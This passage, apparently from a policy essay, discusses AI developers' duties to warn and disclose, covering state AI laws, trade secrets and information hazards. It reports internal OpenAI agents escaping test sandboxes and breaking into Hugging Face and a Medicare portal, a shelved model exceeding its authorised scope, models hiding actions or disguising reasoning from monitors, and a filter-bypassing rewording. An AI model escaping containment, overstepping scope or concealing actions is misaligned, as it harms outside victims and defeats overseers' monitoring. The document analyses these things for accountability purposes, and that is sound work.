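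Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* mentions a broader suit that British Columbia has brought against OpenAI and Sam Altman over the use of the company's technology in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the claim concerns harm to people other than the user. If the province wins, the ruling will strengthen the argument, at least in Canada, that a company should act when a user seems dangerous. No court has decided in either case whether a developer must warn the general public about a danger to everyone, and a ruling that a company should have warned a teenager or his parents would not settle that question.

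### Notice in the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The products liability rules do not strictly apply to these incidents, because OpenAI was testing the models internally and the victims were not its customers. But OpenAI's own conduct endangered the victims, so it owed them ordinary care, and the four conditions in section 10 are a reasonable test of whether it warned them properly.

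| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI finds evidence that its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July | Late September |

Hugging Face is an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and it reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at a hacking test called ExploitGym. On 20 July they found that credentials in the agents' files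 matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and they told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI (2026) published a notice on 21 July.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, counts the ten days from the intrusion. There was no delay if one counts from the day OpenAI connected the two events. It is difficult to fault OpenAI for what it did once it knew.

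What OpenAI should have known is a separate question. Its technical report, published in August, describes several earlier signs. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using Artifactory, a service for downloading software packages, as a message board and a route into other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that installation offline and on 6 July reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a separate flaw.

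OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. A company held to an expert's knowledge, as in Borel, would probably have lost the argument that it could not have known. But OpenAI's main duty was to stop the test, not to warn Hugging Face in June. Stopping it would have protected Hugging Face and everyone else without anyone having to guess whom the agents would attack.

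OpenAI's 21 July notice identified the models involved and explained how they had reached the internet, but did not mention the June and early July alerts. A week later, OpenAI added that agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it would notify the owners. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported complaints from the industry and noted that OpenAI had promised a technical report without saying when. Publishing in stages generally seems right to me, since other companies need an early notice more than a complete one, but OpenAI's first notice was flawed because it left out the facts least flattering to the company.

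The Medicare case went much worse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs and had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later and about twelve weeks after the break-in.

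OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The court in *Tarasoff* gave little weight to that kind of reason when a life was at stake. Much less was at stake here, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but an early warning would also have required very little of the company. It could have written in August that one of its agents seemed to have got into the server, explained how, and said it was still checking. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of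 breaches.

OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff there did not see it for almost 36 hours. Section 10 requires a seller to consider whether a warning will get through, and a company that can arrange a call with a government should not rely on a public mailbox. Services Australia is partly to blame for the delay after that, because it took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. But it did act on the warning, which suggests it could have closed the hole in August.

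Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. The date of that announcement does not show whether Anthropic was slow to warn the victims, which depends on when its staff discovered each breach and when they told each organisation. If its staff should have noticed a breach sooner, Anthropic deserves no more credit for disclosing it than OpenAI does for disclosing the attack on Hugging Face.

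The Australian documents also show why telling the state may not be enough. The prime minister's office did not hear about OpenAI's email until nine days after it was sent. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Secrecy made sense while others could still exploit the flaw, but that reason had largely gone once the portal was offline. Australians did not learn of the breach until their prime minister announced it later that month.

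## Sharing internal risk assessments with regulators and the public

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement that developers disclose dangerous behaviour, alarming capabilities or deception by their models before concrete harm results. Even if the Australian statistics portal that OpenAI's agent broke into had been American, OpenAI would have had no general federal duty to report the break-in.

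Other federal and state laws cover some incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information a breach has exposed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. But a developer whose own testers catch a model hiding its actions may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there is no breach, no injured customer and no effect on investors.

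One bill in Congress would require developers to report such behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. A separate Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that developers are taking precautions. Neither had become law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in mid-September.

### Three state laws and a European code

Three states have passed laws. California's SB 53 came first, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now copies much of it word for word. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Incident reporting in Illinois starts on 1 January 2027, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer whose models people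 in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what the Code requires of signatories.

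| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025 |
| Who must comply | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Developers that sign; the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
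| What large developers publish | A safety framework and, at each release, a summary of risk assessments, results and outside testing | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit with redactions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the risk makes this necessary |
| What only officials receive | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | The framework, model reports and incident reports |
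| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The definition of a reportable incident, which is the same in all three states, matters more than the gap between 15 days and 72 hours. A developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the laws define that term very narrowly. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Nobody has reported an injury from the break-ins at Hugging Face or the Medicare portal,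 so only the deception clause could plausibly apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents evaded its controls without deceiving anyone, and if a court agreed, the company would not have had to report either incident. When a developer does report an incident, the report goes to state officials, who don't have to tell the victim.

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period begins when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The National Law Review warns companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation. OpenAI explained its delay over the Medicare portal by saying that it was still validating the facts, which would be a poor excuse under that rule.

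California's largest fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies. The EU's cap is at least 3 percent of annual revenue for a company of any size. The California and New York fines apply only to large developers, so smaller developers must report incidents but do not face these fines for hiding them. New York can tighten its rules without a new statute, because its Department of Financial Services may consider requiring further reports or publications, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

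### What companies publish

These states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. Vague promises are harder to break, so this rule gives companies a reason to write them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. A framework with "we may" scored lower than one with "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

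Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard. The criteria on transparency produced much more uneven results:

| Commitment in the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
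|---|---|---|---|
| Share evaluation results with the public, government and others | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Publish risk assessments | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Explain the company's governance | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Share information with other companies and government | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All 12 companies scored zero on the last commitment. It may be the most important one for readers, since an outside evaluator's praise means little if the company could have suppressed criticism.

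Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises without checking whether the companies kept them. xAI got 75 percent for its commitment to publish risk assessments, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card) and didn't publish one until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The researchers disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped the company G42 write the framework that came third.

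SB 53 now requires a frontier developer to publish its report by the time it releases a model, so publishing the model card three weeks late would be unlawful in California. The law sets no minimum level of detail for the risk assessment summaries, however, so a company could probably comply with a few pages.

Some companies publish much more than that. Anthropic's framework now provides for regular reports on the risks from its models. For an earlier report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR existing internal documents and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing, for major releases, the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes broader safety overviews. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model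 at the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the top level in its framework, and described a two-week pause in some of its training.

### Models that only the company's staff use

The state laws require a report on a model when its developer makes it available to anyone outside the company. For a model that stays inside the company, the public gets only the framework's general account of how the developer manages internal use.

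OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope staff had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Because OpenAI did not release the model, the state laws did not require it to publish a report on it, so the public has no right to a report on a model that OpenAI considers too unsafe to sell. If staff use the model, OpenAI must send California a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. The failures were probably not reportable incidents, since staff found them in tests.

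OpenAI can fairly reply that holding the model back was the cautious choice. If companies attract criticism whenever they describe a model they have shelved, they will learn to shelve models quietly or to release them. But a model kept inside the company can still be dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were also internal.

Charnock and colleagues propose what a company should disclose about models it uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, writing training code or testing other models. They include models that the public can also use, because a released model may have far more access inside the company. They sort the information into four categories, each of which suggests questions about GPT-6.1 Astra:

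- Capabilities, including how an internal model relates to released ones and where it is much stronger. How much better is GPT-6.1 Astra than GPT-6 Astra at breaking into computer systems?
- Usage, including which tasks staff give the model, how long it works without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Do staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra, and for what?
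- Safety mitigations, including how staff monitor the model and whether they have tested if it can fool the monitors. What stops it from exceeding its scope now?
- Governance, including who has access, which uses the company forbids and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour. Who decided to shelve the release, and what result would change their minds?

The public would get general answers, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues want an update after every significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. By that standard, OpenAI should have published a short account of GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the release. OpenAI could have disclosed how many tasks the model attempted, how often it exceeded its authority and what it did each time, without giving hackers or competitors useful information.

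Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify such an account, but they think a company has little incentive to mislead because others can check its written claims later. That seems too optimistic. A written record deters a company only if someone can eventually check it against the facts, and outsiders may never get to run a model that the company keeps internal.

### Publishing documents and being trustworthy

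The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a more general objection to relying on publication. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she discussed British institutions such as hospitals and schools, which were publishing more about themselves without becoming more trusted. She thought the goal should be for people to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, rather than to trust more overall. To tell them apart, people need information they can follow and check, and a chance to ask questions. An institution that puts everything online is no longer secretive, but it may still be deceiving people, and readers may be unable to pick out what matters.

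O'Neill also argued that publication can make people less frank. A head teacher who knows that parents will read her report may write something bland. Charnock and colleagues mention METR's similar worry that companies under pressure to publish may avoid examining their own practices too closely. People may then keep candid assessments private or not write them at all.

This objection applies quite strongly to system cards. An ordinary reader can't tell whether a score on a biology test is alarming, and a specialist can't tell whether the testers tried hard enough. Illinois requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about the models. A computer can then compare two companies' figures, but it can't check whether either company measured them properly.

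*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside verification and was published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. It starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. The report's recommendations include a stronger system for evaluating models in California and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the state.

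O'Neill could accept most of this, since she wanted accountability to rest on informed and independent judgement. But SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries that the companies write, and the statute gives officials no power to inspect a model or order a test. New York's bill originally required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

Only Illinois requires these audits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but judges only whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and reports, so a company that follows a weak framework could get a good audit. O'Neill criticised this kind of accountability in the same lectures, because auditors who measure performance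 against procedures and targets can miss whether the work is any good.

A better check is to let a capable outsider attack the safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint report on the risks of internal use. Most people could not do this work, but they can judge whether METR is independent, how much access it had and whether a company could edit its findings. Verification therefore answers O'Neill's objection only if the verifiers disclose enough about themselves. Singer and colleagues disclose, beside the contributors' names, that one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives the companies' reports, so readers can decide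 how much those ties matter.

### What a reader needs in order to disagree

If a company announces only that its new model rarely hides its actions and that it judges the risk to be low, readers have no reasoning to dispute. Suppose it publishes its reasoning instead. In 15 of 500 test tasks, or 3 percent, the model hid something it had done. Staff plan to give it 10,000 similar tasks a day, so they expect about 300 concealed actions daily. A monitoring system catches 99 percent of them, leaving about three undetected. The company considers this acceptable because no single action could do serious harm.

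A reader can now disagree with a particular step. If she thinks the monitor will catch only 90 percent, she expects 30 undetected actions a day. Another might accept the figure of three but doubt that the actions are harmless, because agents can work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. A third might point out that the test tasks were shorter than real ones. In each case, both the reader and the company know what evidence would settle the question.

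The number of tests matters even when the results look good. If the model had hidden nothing in 500 tasks, its true rate of concealment could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would be up to 60 concealed actions a day before monitoring caught any. "We found no concealment" would be true, but readers who weren't told the number of tasks tested would probably take too much comfort from it.

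An assessment that readers can dispute therefore has to include:

- the danger the company was testing for, and the result that would have stopped it, fixed before the tests
- which version of the model staff tested, with which safeguards, and how hard they tried to make it misbehave
- all the relevant results, including the bad ones, with the number of attempts
- the assumptions that lead from those results to the company's judgement
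- objections from staff and outside reviewers, in their own words
- what the company left out, and why.

Most frameworks are weakest at defining how much risk the company would accept. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on this, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. When a company publishes a numerical limit, outsiders can notice if the company changes it. xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025, contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August xAI published a final framework that left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues could point this out only because xAI had published the earlier numbers.

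## Trade secrets, dangerous information and the right to know

A company that explains what it left out of a risk assessment usually says that publishing it would help either competitors or people who want to do harm. Keeping information from competitors protects the company's profits, and the public can fairly ask it to give up some of those profits to make everyone safer. But withholding instructions for making a nerve agent protects the public, which would gain nothing from their publication.

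Companies often cite competition and safety together when they withhold information. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" when it left out the model's size, training data and training method. Readers could not tell which reason applied to which omission. An honest company would give a reason for each omission, because the two reasons justify different amounts of secrecy.

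### What counts as a trade secret

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court followed the 1939 Restatement of Torts in defining a trade secret as any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. Information generally known in an industry cannot be a trade secret, and an owner who discloses a secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the trade secret right. Under the current federal definition, which is similar, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

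A cheaper way of training a model would easily qualify as a trade secret. It is less clear whether test results would. A company that hides a result only because customers would leave if they knew is protecting its reputation, whereas the definition concerns what competitors don't know. But safety data can be valuable to competitors too. The parties in *Monsanto* agreed that much of Monsanto's health and safety data contained or related to trade secrets.

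The main argument for protecting such information is that fewer companies would do expensive research if competitors could use the results. The trial court in *Monsanto* found that developing a promising pesticide typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that a company usually waited 14 to 22 years for any return. Monsanto, which was unusually successful, brought to market one of every 10,000 chemicals it tested. It had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data alone. A competitor who could use those data to get its own product approved would avoid that cost and could charge less than Monsanto. Kronman made a similar argument about costly information in general.

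Fairness is another argument for protecting trade secrets, and it would hold even if research carried on as before. The Supreme Court compared trade secrets with other products of a person's "labour and invention", a phrase from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. The trial judge objected that the pesticide law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense".

Both arguments are about competitors. They give a company a reason to hide a danger from its neighbours only because competitors can read whatever the neighbours read. Legislators have dealt with this problem by dividing the information.

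### Laws that override secrecy for hazards

| Law | What people can find out | What a company may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (US, 1986) | Which kinds of hazardous chemical a site holds, and their health effects | The exact identity of a chemical, except in a notice of an emergency release |
| Hazard communication standard (US workplaces, 1983) | A chemical's properties and effects | Its identity and exact concentration |
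| Toxic Substances Control Act (US, 1976) | Health and safety studies | Manufacturing processes and the proportions of a mixture |
| Aarhus Convention (mainly Europe, 1998) | Environmental information that governments hold, including data on emissions | Legitimate commercial secrets that do not concern emissions |

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act two years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It requires companies to tell state and local emergency planners and fire departments about the hazardous chemicals they keep. The trade secrets section, in U.S. Code's *Title 42*, lets a company leave out the exact identity of a chemical if it gives the general class instead, explains why the name is secret, and sends the full version to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company must show four things:

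1. It has told nobody except officials, its own employees and people bound by confidentiality agreements, and it has taken reasonable measures to protect the secret.
2. No other law requires it to make the information public.
3. Disclosure is likely to do substantial harm to its competitive position.
4. Nobody could readily discover the chemical's identity by reverse engineering.

Anyone can petition EPA to review a trade secret claim, and the agency decides within nine months, according to EPA's *EPCRA Section 322* (2022). A doctor who needs the chemical's name to treat a patient can get it by asking in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In a medical emergency, the doctor gets it immediately and can sign later. A state governor can also obtain the name, but may share it only with state employees.

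The workplace standard similarly lets a manufacturer leave a chemical's identity and exact concentration off the safety data sheet (OSHAcademy, *Trade Secrets*), but requires the sheet to describe the chemical's properties and effects (EC&M, *Hazard Communication System Citation Prevention*). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the standard in 1983. A federal appeals court upheld most of it but sent back the definition of a trade secret and the rules on workers' access to secrets. OSHA (1985) published changes in response as an interim rule.

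Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, whether information can be kept secret depends on its subject. The Act's confidentiality rule does not prohibit EPA from disclosing health and safety studies. A company can protect only the parts of these studies that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA disclosure of data*.

People still disagree about whether a health and safety study must name the chemical it tested. Duvall and Franz (2018) argue in *TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* that EPA must balance disclosure against innovation, and that a generic name describing the chemical's structure would tell the public enough. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2012) had already rejected such a balancing test, because the statute defines which parts of a study are secret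 and leaves EPA nothing to weigh. Disclosure is more useful under Earthjustice's reading, since a worker can't match a study of an unnamed substance to the drum in front of her. Customers would have the same problem if an AI company announced that one of its models had hidden its actions in 3 percent of tasks but wouldn't say which model.

Companies tend to claim secrecy freely when nobody checks. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which campaigns for disclosure, says companies claimed confidentiality for half or more of the information they submitted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, including more than 20 percent of health and safety studies. In *Decades of Out of Control CBI*, EDF says this rate is orders of magnitude higher than the rate for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of emissions under the right-to-know act, even for similar information. The right-to-know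 act makes a company justify each claim when it files, which probably explains part of the gap. Even a clear rule does little if the regulator doesn't apply it. In *The Trump EPA’s latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal*, EDF complains that EPA accepted one confidentiality claim without question and published company-written summaries instead of the studies. For four studies it published nothing.

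The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that the United States has not joined, lets anyone request environmental information that governments hold, including what companies have told them, without giving a reason. A government may withhold commercial secrets unless they concern emissions that matter for protecting the environment, but it must release any information it can separate from those secrets. If health is under imminent threat, it must immediately give the people who may be affected any information that could help them protect themselves.

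The distinction between what happens inside a plant and what comes out of it applies fairly well to AI. The way OpenAI trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal resembles a manufacturing process. The break-ins resemble emissions, because they reached people outside the company.

The American AI laws copy the trade secret exception but leave out most of the checks on it. New York's redaction rule, in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is much the same as California's. A developer must describe and justify what it removes, but the section does not require it to send the full text to anyone or to show that disclosure would harm it competitively. The section also gives the public no way to challenge a redaction.

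### Whether publication confiscates a company's property

In 1978 Congress amended the federal pesticide law to let EPA show health, safety and environmental data to qualified members of the public, even if the data were trade secrets. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

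The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property where state law treats them that way, and that disclosure destroys their value as secrets. But it decided whether there had been a taking based mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data.

- Before 22 October 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto could not count on it.
- Between that date and 30 September 1978, the law explicitly promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Disclosing data from those years could be a taking, and the government might owe compensation.
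- After 30 September 1978, Monsanto knew that EPA could disclose the data and submitted them anyway, because it wanted permission to sell its products. That was not a taking.

A legislature can therefore make AI safety data public if it announces the rule before companies submit the data. Developers might object that Monsanto got permission to sell in return for its data, while an American company needs no permission to release a model. The difference is real, but the Court also quoted a 1919 ruling that a manufacturer's right to secrecy is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product.

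Congress had also limited what competitors could do with the data. EPA could not give them to representatives of multinational pesticide companies without consent. For ten years, a competitor could not use another company's data on a new ingredient to get its own product approved, and for the next five years it could do so only if it offered payment. A neighbour could therefore read a study without a competitor being able to exploit it, which answers much of the argument that disclosure is unfair. Publishing AI test results should give competitors even less of an unfair advantage, because a test of one company's model cannot show that another company's model is safe.

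### Information hazards

The case for keeping information from attackers owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard. An idea hazard can do harm without any details, as when one country's nuclear explosion shows other countries that a bomb can be built. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already in the published literature, which can help an attacker choose among the countless ways of doing harm.

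This complicates the advice to publish a finding and leave out the recipe. A system card that names the virus a model is best at explaining contains no recipe, but still gives an attacker useful information. But every warning draws some attention to a danger, so a company could use this argument to suppress all of them. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression can make things worse. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

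His definition also covers harm to companies. One of his categories, the intellectual property hazard, is the risk that a company's position will weaken because another firm obtains its intellectual property. An executive who calls her company's training method an information hazard is therefore using the term correctly, even if the danger is only to her shareholders. When a company uses the term, listeners should ask who would be harmed.

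Bostrom leaves open whether dangerous information should be restricted. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. Where partial information causes the harm, he thinks the remedy may be to provide more. He observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, but he also thinks future science may produce information that could lead to human extinction if misused.

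### GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two young researchers had already trained and published a model of the same size.

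Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the fears do look exaggerated for that model. But OpenAI still seems to have used the argument honestly. It told the public what it was holding back and why, published its results, and ended the restriction once the reason for it had weakened.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after placing it at the top level of its framework for hacking ability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had a much stronger reason to restrict this model than it had with GPT-2, since its own agents had broken into other organisations that summer. A restricted release can also give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool. OpenAI disclosed the level the model had reached, so the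 public knew roughly what it was withholding.

A less honest company could stretch the same argument to hide how often its model disobeyed instructions in tests, even though keeping the model away from hackers doesn't require it. It could choose only friendly testers and call that a safety measure, or keep access exclusive after a competitor had released an equally capable model, because exclusive access sells for more. Withholding GPT-2 became harder to justify once someone else had published a similar model.

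### A test for withholding a finding

A company that wants to keep a finding secret for the public's sake should be able to answer four questions about it.

1. Would disclosure help an attacker do something that he could not easily do already?
2. Could a regulator or a vetted outside evaluator receive the information instead?
3. Can the company publish its conclusion without the method?
4. When will the reason for secrecy lapse?

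If disclosure would not help an attacker, the company has to either rely on trade secret law or publish. If it can't say when its reason for withholding the information will expire, it is asking for permanent secrecy and needs a much stronger justification.

#### A biological uplift result

Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to do a dangerous thing. Suppose a company asks 60 people with no laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Half can use its model, and the other half can use only the internet. Experts judge 18 of the 30 plans made with the model workable (60 percent), compared with 6 of the 30 made without it (20 percent).

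The name of the virus, the prompts and the steps at which the model helped would be useful to an attacker. A government laboratory or a vetted evaluator can study these details, and needs to, because the result depends on what the experts counted as workable. The company can publish the two rates and the size of the groups, which readers need to judge how seriously to take the result and which would give an attacker almost no help. With groups this small, the true gap between the rates could be anywhere from about 17 to 63 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level.

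An attacker who reads the published rates learns that the model is worth trying. The company should therefore strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model before it publishes the rates, and tell the government in the meantime. After that it has no reason to hold back the rates. It may always have reason to withhold the steps, since a virus does not become less dangerous with time.

#### A weak safeguard

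Suppose a company's staff discover a way of rewording requests that gets dangerous chemistry past a model's filter in 40 of 100 attempts. An attacker could use it the same day, so the company may keep the wording secret for now. It can give the wording immediately to a regulator and to an evaluator, who may find that the proposed repair doesn't work. Because the same trick often works on other companies' models, those companies need to know about it too. Once the company has repaired the filter, it can tell the public that the weakness existed, how often the trick worked and how long it was open.

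The reason for secrecy ends once the flaw is fixed, and the company partly controls when that happens. If it need not publish until then, it has little reason to hurry. Computer security researchers therefore set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish a flaw whether or not the manufacturer has fixed it. AI developers could set themselves a similar deadline, which only a regulator could extend. If the company has published the model's weights, the wording that gets past the filter may stay dangerous for years, and the company should immediately tell users that they cannot rely on the filter.

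#### A training technique

A technique that makes a model cheaper to train mostly interests competitors. If an attacker could not afford to train a model even with the technique, publishing it would not help him, and the company should say that it is protecting a trade secret. That is a legitimate reason, and the company may keep the technique secret for as long as it has commercial value.

The answer changes if the technique makes the model more dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI research in which models could learn to hide their intentions when developers monitored their written reasoning during training. A company that had trained a model this way would be concealing a hazard if it said nothing, because its own monitors and any outside evaluators might trust reasoning that the model had learned to disguise. The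 right-to-know act suggests that the company can keep the exact recipe secret, as a chemical plant does with a chemical's exact name, but should publish the general class of technique and its known effects. The company could warn evaluators in one sentence that training rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and this would tell a competitor very little.

### How much more companies could publish

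Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. In its central claim on disclosure, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could increase transparency at "minimal, if any, cost" to priorities such as security and trade secrets. This claim is sometimes overstated as "no cost to security". They argued that the industry is not yet at the Pareto frontier, the point at which more of one good thing requires less of another.

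They supported this with rules about particular kinds of information. Companies can publish general details of a risk without weakening security, especially if other models have already shown the same risk. They should notify whoever can fix a specific vulnerability before disclosing it publicly. They can publish what their competitors already know with almost no loss of competitive advantage, and they can give sensitive commercial information to the government. Most of the material would take little extra work to produce, because companies already write it for their own use.

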